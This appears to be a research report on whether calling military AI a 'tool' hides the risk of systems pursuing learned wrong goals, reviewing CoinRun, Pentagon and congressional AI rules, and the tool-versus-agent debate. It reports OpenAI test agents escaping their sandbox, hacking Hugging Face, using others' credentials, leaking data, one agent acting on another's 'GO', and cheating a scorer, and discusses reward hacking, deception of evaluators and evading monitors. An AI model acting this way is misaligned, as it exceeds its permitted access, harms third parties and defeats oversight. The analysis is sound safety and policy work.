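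| Description | Where the objective comes from | Expected failure | Prescribed check | What an analyst may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | Malfunction or misuse | Reliability tests, user training | Competent pursuit of a goal nobody chose |
| Weapon | The commander who authorises its use | A strike on the wrong target | Weapons testing, human judgment over force | Harm that involves no strike |
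| Adviser | The person who asks for advice | Bad advice that people trust | Human review | Options the system never presents, actions it takes itself |
| Subordinate | The commander, though the subordinate has other aims | Disobedience, misunderstanding, shirking | Clear intent, audits, punishment | A proxy goal that serves no obvious interest |
| Insider | The organisation, though the insider may depart from it | Leaks, sabotage, theft, careless mistakes | Vetting, monitoring, limited access | A wrong goal pursued through permitted actions |
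| Accident-prone system | Designers, who give each part its function | Small faults that combine | More slack, simpler design, a way to stop | A system that works steadily towards the wrong result |

#### The Patriot shootdowns

The accident description best explains the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The adviser description helps explain the loss of the Tornado, because the Patriot's operators accepted the system's wrong identification. An analyst who treated the Patriot as a tool would also have examined roughly the right things, because its identification equipment and classification criteria were poor.

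The insider description works poorly here. A Patriot battery had authorised access to missiles and unwittingly did harm with them, so it meets the official definition of an insider risk except that it isn't a person. Because the definition covers both spies and radar computers, it doesn't help much in predicting what either will do. Pistillo and colleagues base their predictions mainly on their list of observed behaviors, not on the word "insider".

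#### The CoinRun agent

None of the six descriptions would have led an analyst to expect the CoinRun agent to run past the coin. No part of it broke, and nobody misused it. It was a single small network in a simple game, so it had little of the complexity that Perrow's theory uses to explain accidents. It did nothing that a monitor would flag as forbidden. An analyst who thought of it as a subordinate would at least have allowed for different aims, but would have had no reason to guess that its aim was to go right. The adversarial testing that Pistillo and colleagues recommend could have exposed the problem if somebody had thought to move the coin.

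CoinRun is a toy environment, and the researchers set up the training so that this could happen. But it is the only one of the three cases that a wrong goal fully explains, and the six descriptions are least useful for it. To predict it, an analyst has to ask which other goals would have earned the same reward in training.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

Several rows of the table apply to the July 2026 incident. Much of it looks like a normal accident. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet but let them reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server had limited internet access so that it could download the packages. OpenAI's monitors covered other work but not this test. Each decision probably seemed reasonable by itself, but together they left the agents a way out. The agents also affected one another in ways nobody planned. One hesitated to run unauthorised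 code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

An analyst who thought of the agents as insiders would have expected some of the same events. The agents gained administrator privileges, used other people's credentials and copied private data into a public dataset.

Neither description explains why the agents found another way out after OpenAI had rebuilt the server. Accident researchers usually assume that faults combine by chance, as they did at Three Mile Island, where one of the faults was moisture from the leaky seal. An agent with a goal can instead search for the combination it needs. Suppose one sequence of actions in 10,000 leads out of a test environment. An agent that chose sequences at random would find it once in 10,000 attempts on average. If 1,200 agents shared notes and never repeated one another, they could try every sequence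 in nine attempts each. Accident theory still shows where systems are fragile, but its usual advice to add safeguards works less well against an agent that is looking for a way around them.

### Which warnings came before July 2026?

Matching descriptions to incidents is easy once everyone knows what happened. By 21 July, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) had reported that the models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, and that explanation now seems obvious. A fairer test is whether OpenAI could have learned what to change from anything published earlier.

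Scharre warned in 2016 that many copies of an autonomous system could fail together. He was right about the scale, but he was writing about weapons with ordinary faults. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published in summer 2025 by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, came closer to identifying the cause. It warned that a military agent might optimise a proxy measure, learn to deceive its evaluators, or behave well only while being tested. OpenAI's agents did pursue a proxy and try to deceive a scorer. The article also described Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for AI-assisted military planning, but the article's warnings about misalignment were too general to show an engineer what to do about it.

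Sahoo warned in March 2026 that groups of agents could escape control through cascade severance, in which agents react defensively to one another. OpenAI found nearly the opposite problem in its agents, which had been too willing to adopt goals from agents they knew nothing about. Also in March, CNAS came closer to what happened when it described models that store credentials and gain lasting access to other machines.

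The June memorandum from Pistillo and colleagues gave the most useful general advice. It warned that models might secretly increase their access and try to escape oversight, and it recommended continuous monitoring that could block harmful actions. OpenAI has since required such monitoring for training and tests that involve its most capable tool-using models. However, the memorandum was about models deployed in government, not a developer's own experiments, and it did not mention agents that pool their work. It also listed blackmail and whistleblowing, which do not appear in OpenAI's account of the incident, so its correct warnings may partly reflect how many dangers it listed.

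The most specific warning came from ExploitGym, which had said that some of its tasks might have no solution. This warning was unrelated to goals. OpenAI could have responded by removing the tasks that no model had ever solved or letting agents give up on them. It now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

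## Does the tool framing change what defence institutions look for?

The tool framing hides a risk only if it causes defence institutions to overlook that risk. They might call AI a tool and fail to test for wrong goals for other reasons, such as being in a hurry, short of money, unsure how to run such a test, or unconvinced that the risk is real. One way to find out is to change only the wording and see whether people respond differently, as psychologists have done for other subjects. Another is to read the rules on what armed forces must test. This evidence suggests that the everyday word "tool" does less harm than a few narrow definitions in official texts, and that a shortage of accepted tests and the low priority given to the problem probably matter more than either.

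### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on wording are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real wild beast or a real virus. Those who imagined a beast all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus all wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. Other people then read a short report that described crime in Addison, an invented American city, as either a wild beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement measures such as more police, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus.

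An 18-point difference is large for a one-sentence change, though most people in both groups favored enforcement. If the tool framing works the same way, an officer who hears that an AI tool has failed will think first of repairing it or retraining its users, as people do with real tools.

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports a later series of experiments in which people chose from a list of measures, and the metaphor still affected their choices. Very few participants thought the metaphor had played an important part in their decision. So adding a test for wrong goals to a checklist might not fully make up for calling the AI a tool, and officers who insist that the word makes no difference to them could be mistaken.

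Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* The report on Addison had also described the city's "defense systems" as weakened, and figures of speech like this could have influenced readers too. Their four experiments therefore included versions without this extra imagery and a version with no metaphor for crime. In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's opinions beforehand. People favored enforcement more after reading about crime, but it made no difference whether the report called crime a beast or a virus. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied with new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They found that general opinion on crime had shifted since their early work but that the metaphors still influenced people. The effect may well be real, but it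 seems to depend on the exact text and on what readers already think.

### From crime to AI, and from the public to engineers

A few experiments have varied the words used to describe AI. In 2020, Ziv Epstein and colleagues told people about an AI system that had produced a work of art, describing it as either a tool or an agent. When it was described as an agent, people held the artist less responsible and the people who had built the technology more responsible. In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 people, in which they called the same kind of system an algorithm, a computer program, artificial intelligence or another term. The term changed how complex people thought the system was and how they judged it, including how much they trusted it.

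These results make it more plausible that the word "tool" affects how people think about AI, but they concern trust and blame. Neither study measured whether people looked for an AI goal that nobody had chosen.

Most participants in such experiments are members of the public who read a short text and answer at once, whereas a test engineer spends months with a system, knows a good deal about how it works, and gets comments from colleagues. Suppose a reviewer has a 20 percent chance of asking what an agent has learned to pursue if it is called a tool, and a 35 percent chance if it is described neutrally. With ten independent reviewers, the chance that nobody asks is about 11 percent under the tool wording and 1 percent under the neutral one. Review would therefore catch most omissions with either wording. But if all ten reviewers learned the same description from the same manual, they would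 tend to overlook the same things, and adding more reviewers would help much less.

An army could test this directly by giving officers and engineers descriptions of a network-defence agent that are identical except that half call it a tool. Each person would write a test plan for the agent. Researchers would count the plans that included a situation where pursuing a likely proxy goal would lead to different actions than pursuing the intended goal. If 20 percent of the plans did so under the tool wording and 38 percent under the other, the same gap as in the first crime experiment, a study with about 100 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

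### What the weapons directive covers

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The original version, from November 2012, aimed to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. Its list of possible causes, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks, but not a goal learned in training. However, the list is explicitly incomplete, and officials wrote it years before armed forces had anything like today's agents, so the omission is weak evidence about the effect of the word "tool".

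*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a Pentagon directive, requires weapons to complete engagements within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions" (text from ETO AGORA's public archive of AI rules). A weapon that can't do so has to stop or ask an operator. The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (March 2026).

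This comes close to a requirement about the intended objective. A test team could cite it to justify changing a scenario so that the commander's aim and a likely proxy require different actions, much as the CoinRun researchers moved the coin. But the directive does not require this, and a weapon that stayed within its limits in every test would pass regardless of what goal it had learned to pursue.

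The directive also leaves out many of the systems in which a wrong goal is most likely to matter. It does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it excludes the agents planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, however much freedom they have. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out another gap. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. Software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones could meet that definition, but in practice people still apply it to the drone or the munition. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that only gives the orders. If CSIS is right, the label "weapon", rather than "tool", narrows what defence institutions look for in this case.

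President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, due in early September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said the update was still pending and called for tighter definitions.

### A risk the Pentagon named and accepted

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, suggests that at least some people at the Pentagon see the problem. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment". The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its own AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

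The department has accepted the risk of imperfect alignment rather than overlooked it, but it does not know how large the risk is and is not trying to find out. Hegseth did not define alignment, and the strategy neither limits how imperfect it may be nor asks anyone to measure it. The strategy orders measurements of how fast projects deploy AI, how quickly they improve it, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but an agent with a proxy goal could do very well on all of these. This makes it difficult to say that the department has made a decision about the risk in the way a commander does when accepting a known 2 percent risk of losing a convoy.

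The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles to rapid fielding. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials should deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet this schedule is to be a main criterion for buying models.

### Steerable tools

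The June order to rewrite the weapons directive was part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the national security agencies. The memorandum contains the best evidence that people can call AI a tool and still think about its objectives. It opens with a promise that "those tools will be available when they matter most", then requires every AI system the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, controllable and steerable. Steerability means "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

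However, shaping a system's behaviour is different from checking the result. People steered the robot arm very effectively, but it ended up only appearing to grasp the object.

In its discussion of testing, the memorandum lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but not steerability. It does tell agencies to prioritise research on steerability. It also gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, and those methods could include a search for wrong goals.

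The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" is a better example of how a framing could hide the risk of wrong goals. It covers degraded performance and lost or spilled data, and its examples are technical malfunctions and attacks by adversaries. An agent that works well towards the wrong goal does not show degraded performance. If agents at a US agency did what OpenAI's agents did in July and data leaked, officials would have a clear reason to treat it as an incident, but they would probably classify it as a malfunction or an attack. They might not count the first weeks, when OpenAI's agents were only leaving one another notes on a shared server, as an incident at all.

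This definition turns the tool framing from a metaphor into a rule, so it can have an effect without influencing how anyone thinks. An officer who had never called an agent a tool would still have to fill in a form with no suitable category.

### The defence acts

Congress writes its annual defence acts under less time pressure than a commander in wartime. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, runs to 1,259 pages, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. It contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Three of them bear closely on how officials should assess models, and none of the three mentions alignment or learned objectives. All of them leave room for a test of wrong goals, as does the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act:

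| Provision | What it orders | Where a test for wrong goals could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1533 | A Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI models | Testing procedures and records of how a model was developed |
| Section 1535 | A committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI | Policy on reducing risk and on human override |
| Section 6603 | Testing standards for the intelligence agencies | Benchmarks for safety and trustworthiness |
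| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Human supervision, fail-safes and a store of incident data | The category of "unintended behavior" |

Section 1533 may be the most useful of these. The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires documentation of how developers built each model. If the documentation included the rewards a supplier used in training, a military customer could ask which other goals would have earned the same rewards.

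However, the Pentagon has to assess only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year. A cyber agent run by 30 specialists would escape the mandatory assessment, however much of a network it could reach. A system that the Pentagon is still testing would also escape it, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) makes the general point that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

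The schedule is also slow, with the framework due in June 2027 and the assessments in January 2028. If the Pentagon keeps fielding new models within 30 days of release, it may replace some of the models it assesses before it finishes assessing the rest.

ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to propose ways to keep people making decisions and to "prevent the misuse" of advanced AI. Misuse is one of the two risks that people already recognise when they treat AI as a tool. But the committee must also examine whether people could override an AI system, which suggests that Congress was worried about the system itself and not just its users. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. By 30 June, three months after the deadline for setting it up, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign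 that the Pentagon had done so. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027.

Section 6603, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the intelligence agencies to set benchmarks for nine qualities, including safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The common uses it mentions are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, for which counting errors works quite well. These examples suggest that the drafters had classifiers in mind rather than agents. Officials who followed the examples closely could comply with the law without testing any system that plans.

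The drafts for 2027 are more promising on incidents. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. An engineer could record a skilled pursuit of the wrong goal as unintended behavior without having to determine its cause. Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which would help investigators work out what goal a system had been pursuing. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed its own program to report, track and analyze AI incidents. Liang wrote in the summer that the Senate text's passage through Congress was uncertain.

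### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a military model should come with limits chosen by its supplier. The Pentagon's January strategy told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave them 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" into contracts. On this view, the law sets the limits and the user decides everything else, as with any other equipment.

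Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. NSPM-11 later required agencies to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without government approval. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that links this requirement to the dispute.

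Much of this dispute was about contracts, and a supplier can restrict how a product is used without believing that the product has values. Car rental companies, for example, may forbid customers to race. CNAS, however, traces the dispute partly to different views of how to deal with unreliable or misaligned models in military work.

A contract clause allowing "any lawful use" sets out what a commander may ask a model to do, but the model's response also depends on its training. Anthropic trains its Claude models to hold certain values and publishes a document that describes them. If the Pentagon removes a restriction from a contract, the model's learned tendency to refuse may remain. Likewise, adding a clause that forbids an action doesn't teach the model to avoid it.

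The January strategy partly reflects this. It bars models with ideological "tuning" that gets in the way of truthful answers, and it gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". Such a benchmark would test for a disposition that a supplier's training put into a model and that its military user did not choose. The strategy otherwise treats models as equipment to buy and replace quickly, but the tool framing has not stopped the Pentagon from looking for one kind of learned disposition when its leaders cared enough about the result.

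### Haste, cost, missing tests or low priority?

Haste is the most obvious alternative explanation. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as shifting priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption, and the January strategy is even more explicit about speed.

But a deadline of 30 days leaves time for some useful tests. Suppose a realistic mission takes an agent eight hours and testers can run 100 missions at once. They could finish 3,000 missions in ten days. To be fairly sure of meeting a situation that arises once in 10,000 missions, they would need to run about 30,000, which would take 100 days. Haste can explain why testers don't look for such rare situations, but it is a weaker reason for not looking at all. It also can't explain why the 2026 defence act doesn't mention the objectives of the Pentagon's major systems, since the act allows two years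 to assess them.

Money is part of the explanation. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its main operational test office by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would give that office more work. The computing need not be expensive. If each of those 3,000 missions cost $100 to run, the total would be $300,000, a small sum for a major defence program. Skilled testers and realistic copies of military networks cost far more. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range, but only if money is available.

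The lack of accepted tests explains more about what defence institutions look for than the tool framing does. CNAS observes that alignment research offers few robust signals of whether a developer has done enough, and that outsiders struggle to judge a developer's efforts. An official who wanted to require proof that an agent had the right goal would not know what proof to ask for.

A crude requirement could also make things worse. Models sometimes write down a plan to deceive or get around instructions, which gives monitors a chance to catch them. CNAS warns that if the government punishes suppliers whenever such reasoning appears, they may train their models to stop writing it down without fixing the behavior. In experiments on reward hacking, models that were told they could exploit flaws in their training tasks did not go on to misbehave more widely. A contract that banned developers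 from tolerating any cheating in training might therefore leave the army with a less trustworthy model.

Even so, the Pentagon has published some workable methods. Its 2025 testing guidebook warns about reward hacking and describes tests that could have revealed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal. This is more evidence that calling AI a tool does not strongly affect what the Pentagon looks for, because the guidebook was written in an institution where that language is common. But the guidebook is only advisory, and the binding texts do not require its most relevant tests.

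The remaining explanation is that leaders don't take the risk seriously enough to make anyone look for it. Hegseth did not deny that models can be misaligned, but the strategy set a 90-day deadline for measuring a model's objectivity and none for measuring its alignment, which suggests that alignment concerned its author less. The strategy, NSPM-11 and the committee drafts were all written before the attack on Hugging Face was publicly disclosed, and officials writing today might rank the risk differently.

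Wording may have contributed to that low priority, since people who think of a system as equipment have less reason to ask about its aims. The documents can't show whether it did, because no similar institution wrote the same rules at the same time in different words. It is clearer from them that replacing "tools" with "agents" in the opening of NSPM-11 would change nobody's duties, whereas if the White House expanded the definition of an incident to include a system competently pursuing an unintended objective, agencies would have to prepare for such cases and try to detect them.

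## What can be said for keeping the tool framing?

If the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals comes from systems that plan and act for themselves, an army could avoid it by buying systems that don't. "Tool" would then be an accurate description of those systems and a design requirement for the engineers who build them. AI researchers have argued over this idea since 2012. Others defend the word because they want to keep people answerable for what machines do, and some worry that talk of machines with goals distracts from the errors that have already killed people.

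### Software that advises but does not act

The debate began when Karnofsky (2012), then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity that feared a superhuman AI with the wrong goal. Karnofsky offered Google Maps as an example of a safer design. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate these steps and leave out the second. Karnofsky thought that even an AI far more intelligent than people could work this way, and that people should expect it to.

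A convoy planner that only displays routes can't send trucks anywhere, which is a real safeguard. But it can still have learned the wrong objective. If it was trained to favor roads without attack reports, it will rank the unpatrolled valley first whether or not it can send the trucks itself. Karnofsky accepts that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but sees no reason to expect it to trick anyone. The planner's ranking would be wrong without any trickery, because training built the mistake into its scores. Keeping the planner advisory gives an officer the chance to catch the error, and one who knows the valley probably would, but an officer who approves 200 routes a day might miss it.

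The forecast has held up less well than the design advice. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a later forum post, treats it as a fairly concrete, checkable prediction, and the leading developers now sell agents that act on their own. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls guessing that the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI's goals. He later concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. This weakens an argument from authority, but it doesn't show that advisory software is unsafe.

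### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. One of its two main arguments is economic. As the software gets better, its users gain more by removing the person who approves its actions. Suppose a program takes 45 seconds to analyse a radar contact and an officer takes 15 seconds to approve a response. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 60 seconds to 19.5, and the officer's approval then takes up 77 percent of that time. Speeding up the program further can't bring the total below 15 seconds.

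Gwern also argues that the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect next, how long to think and when to consult another program, while a tool has to work with what it is given. A drone that can fly around a building will usually identify it better than a classifier that has one photograph. An agent that has learned when acting doesn't help should never do worse than a tool, since it can limit itself to giving advice in those cases.

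That last argument depends on the agent using its freedom for its user's purposes. If its learned objective differs from the intended one, extra freedom can make it more capable but less useful, as with the imaginary base-defence agent that could move its own sensor.

Chess illustrates both the pressure to remove people from decisions and the assumption that the machine has the right goal. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but from around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, even stray mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. Removing the person made sense because winning at chess has an exact definition that the program and its user share. A commander can't give a targeting agent an exact definition of success, so the person who slows the agent down may also be the only one who notices that it is pursuing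 the wrong goal.

Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that someone hacks a whole drone fleet may slow the move towards autonomy. These concerns should matter more to an army than to a company that recommends videos. The argument is good evidence of a steady pressure towards autonomy, but it does not show that armed forces must give in to that pressure everywhere.

### Bounded services

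In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can have very capable AI without building general-purpose agents. He describes a future in which many separate systems each provide a bounded service, such as translation or engineering design. A translation system can draw on wide knowledge of the world and still only translate. Some of these services may be agents, but developers would give each one a limited task and limited resources, and other systems could check its work.

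Drexler agrees with Gwern that when speed is critical, as in missile guidance, military rivals will push one another to let AI control the action. But he argues that strategy is different because it allows time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader could choose among them quickly if necessary. People can also deliberate over a plan in advance without slowing its execution, as the United States did when it spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that includes very fast responses. Drexler therefore expects senior leaders to keep strategic authority.

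This division leaves tactical work to machines, and the Army's planned cyber agents would do that work. But the agents may also make choices with strategic effects, for example if one that has lost contact disables a network civilians use.

If developers reward a planning aid whenever a commander adopts its plan, it may learn to make plans look attractive. Drexler proposes optimising advice for the results it would produce if followed, not for whether anyone follows it. For instance, developers could score the aid on how accurately it forecast each plan's casualties. This rule is practical, but Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing for the wrong reasons.

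### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build powerful AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

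It could serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the harm each proposed action might cause. Bengio and colleagues want it to average over every plausible interpretation of its instructions instead of settling on one. Suppose a commander's order has two readings. On the first, which is 95 percent likely to be right, a proposed strike has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a protected building. On the second, it is certain to hit one. A planner that adopted the likelier reading would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent and go ahead. Averaging over both readings gives a risk of about 5.1 percent, so a guardrail with a 1 percent limit would block the strike.

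*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical argument that such a predictor would probably be safe. Developers would train it on fixed data and never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. It would be dangerous only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Under the paper's theorem, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that does this by chance, if such predictors are rare to begin with and nothing in training favours them.

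The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. An essential step is to mark each piece of training text as either an observed fact or somebody's claim, and Bengio and colleagues describe only the requirements for this step, not a finished method. One requirement is that nobody has selected the observations to mislead the system. An army would struggle to guarantee this, because a competent enemy tries to control what the other side observes.

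A user could also turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, then carry out the answers. Programmers can leave out the step that executes an action, as Karnofsky observes, but they can just as easily put it back. For this reason, *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer in a wider set of safeguards. In its example, an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and separate software compares the estimates with fixed limits before allowing the patch.

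In this line of work, engineers have to design a system to be a tool and show that it is one, rather than assume it is one because a person typed the instructions.

### What narrow design can and cannot do

Developers who do build agents can limit the same three ingredients. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an agent for a single field, restricting its actions to that field, and having it plan only a short way ahead. An agent that never plans beyond its current task has little reason to resist being switched off when the task ends.

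But a narrow system can still learn the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent was about as narrow as a system can be, and it learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Its narrowness did guarantee that the mistake stayed inside a video game. Narrow design therefore seems to limit the damage from a wrong goal more reliably than it prevents one. Bengio and colleagues add that several narrow agents might still collude, so a limit on each agent may not limit the group.

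Davidovic would keep some agents away from lethal decisions altogether, including those built on language models that combine battlefield data. Such an agent chooses sensors, weighs evidence, prioritizes subgoals and decides when to ask a person for help. Davidovic argues that these choices largely determine who gets hit, even if an officer approves the strike. The paper compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor about a suspect's gun but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor files the charge because of what the police officer chose to share.

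The comparison is persuasive, but people filter information too. Commanders have always relied on staff to decide what is worth reporting. An army can question staff officers about what they left out, whereas a language model's account of its own choices may be unreliable.

Davidovic concludes that using these agents in lethal operations will be unjustifiable for the foreseeable future, but considers a ban unrealistic because militaries are already adopting them. The paper instead recommends new testing methods and limits on how far human judgment may be removed from the outcome. It also suggests writing some of an agent's controls in ordinary code that no language model interprets, so that a rule to stop at a certain boundary would not depend on how the agent reads it.

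### Speed, jamming and rivalry

War adds pressures beyond the commercial ones. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, and Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to build it. A commander could then state a desired effect in one sentence and let the agent work out the steps.

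Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider how wars other than direct clashes between great powers might make people lose control of advanced AI. They offer three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Why it might be true | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| War leads to hastier deployment | Delay costs more, so leaders accept weaker safety work | Leaders may prefer predictable systems when failure could lose the war |
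| War leads people to give AI more access and authority | Long wars use up the staff who would otherwise do the work | AI may support human decision-makers instead of replacing them |
| War makes failures harder to detect and stop | Many systems interact, and nobody may have safe access to inspect them | Satellite images and AI monitoring may make war zones easier to observe |

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not estimate the size of any effect. All three hypotheses also require the countries or groups at war to have very capable AI, which they may not get soon. The first hypothesis depends on whether safety reduces speed or performance. If a safer model worked just as well, a commander in a hurry would have no reason to choose a less safe one.

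Jamming puts more direct pressure on armies to use more agentic systems, because a drone that needs permission for each action is useless once the enemy blocks its link. But armies can often respond with a better tool instead. In Ukraine, both sides have used software that keeps a drone on a target its pilot has already chosen, much as a homing missile does. They have also connected drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cables, which keep a person in control because radio jamming doesn't affect them.

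Where only an agent will do, the choice depends on how often it would pursue the wrong target, which is hard to measure. Suppose a remotely controlled drone completes 40 percent of its missions under jamming and an independent agent completes 80 percent, but the agent pursues the wrong target in a share *p* of missions, and each such error does enough harm to cancel out 20 successful missions. The agent is then worth 0.8 − 20*p* successes per mission, so it is better than the drone only if *p* is below 2 percent. About 150 independent test missions without such an error could support the claim that *p* is that low, provided the enemy didn't then change the conditions.

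Rivalry makes it harder to wait for better evidence. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that leaders who believe early adoption brings a decisive advantage will take steps they can't easily reverse. Karnofsky heard a similar objection in 2012, that people would build agents to gain power over their competitors. The reply was that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore theories about how to give AI good goals, so they would have to be stopped by security measures. That works poorly when governments are the ones rushing, because they control most of the security forces.

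### Who answers for a tool?

Calling AI a tool keeps responsibility with the people who use it. An officer can't avoid blame by saying the machine decided, just as a soldier who fires at the wrong house can't blame the rifle. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, defend the same principle without relying on the word "tool". They insist that a system's autonomy exempts nobody from accountability, and they divide responsibility among the designers who write its basic logic, the commanders who set the mission and its limits, and the supervisors who can stop it. A permanent record of the system's actions and its operators' inputs would let investigators work out who did what.

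An army can keep the rule that people are responsible for what an AI system does without predicting that users will determine the system's goals. In many legal systems, dog owners have to pay for their dogs' bites and employers have to pay for some of their employees' mistakes, even though they did not choose what the dog or employee wanted at the time. Nichols's plan for commanding AI agents also leaves all the responsibility with people.

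Dropping the prediction should make the rule fairer. A commander who believes an agent has the goal it was given has no reason to ask for evidence about what it learned in training. If the agent then pursues something else, the commander takes the blame for a risk that the official description had ruled out. A commander who knows about the risk can reasonably be expected to ask for that evidence and to limit the agent's permissions if the evidence is weak. The supplier would be responsible for the rewards it used in training, and the official who certified the model would be responsible for the tests.

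Deciding where in the process to put the person is harder. Annett and Giordano would require immediate human approval for choosing and engaging targets, but would give AI more freedom in gathering and sorting intelligence. Davidovic thinks the decisive judgments happen during that sorting. If that is right, someone who only gives final approval is legally answerable but has little control. Davidovic also notes that people want human judgment in the use of force for several reasons, including responsibility, safety and human dignity. Naming an officer may provide responsibility but do very little for safety or dignity.

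### Goals without minds

The tool framing also discourages people from seeing the machine as a person. Annett and Giordano point out that a system can perform some functions autonomously without being autonomous as a whole. They want officials to specify which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how the limits work in practice. For example, a network-defence program might search for intruders freely, block only addresses on an approved list, and never disconnect a server. An engineer can learn much more from that description than from the label "autonomous agent", and people who read it are less likely to imagine an electronic soldier.

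A list of functions can still leave out an objective that connects them. The imaginary base-defence agent controls its interceptors and its sensor. Giving it either one looks reasonable on its own, and the danger appears only when someone asks what the agent would achieve by using them together.

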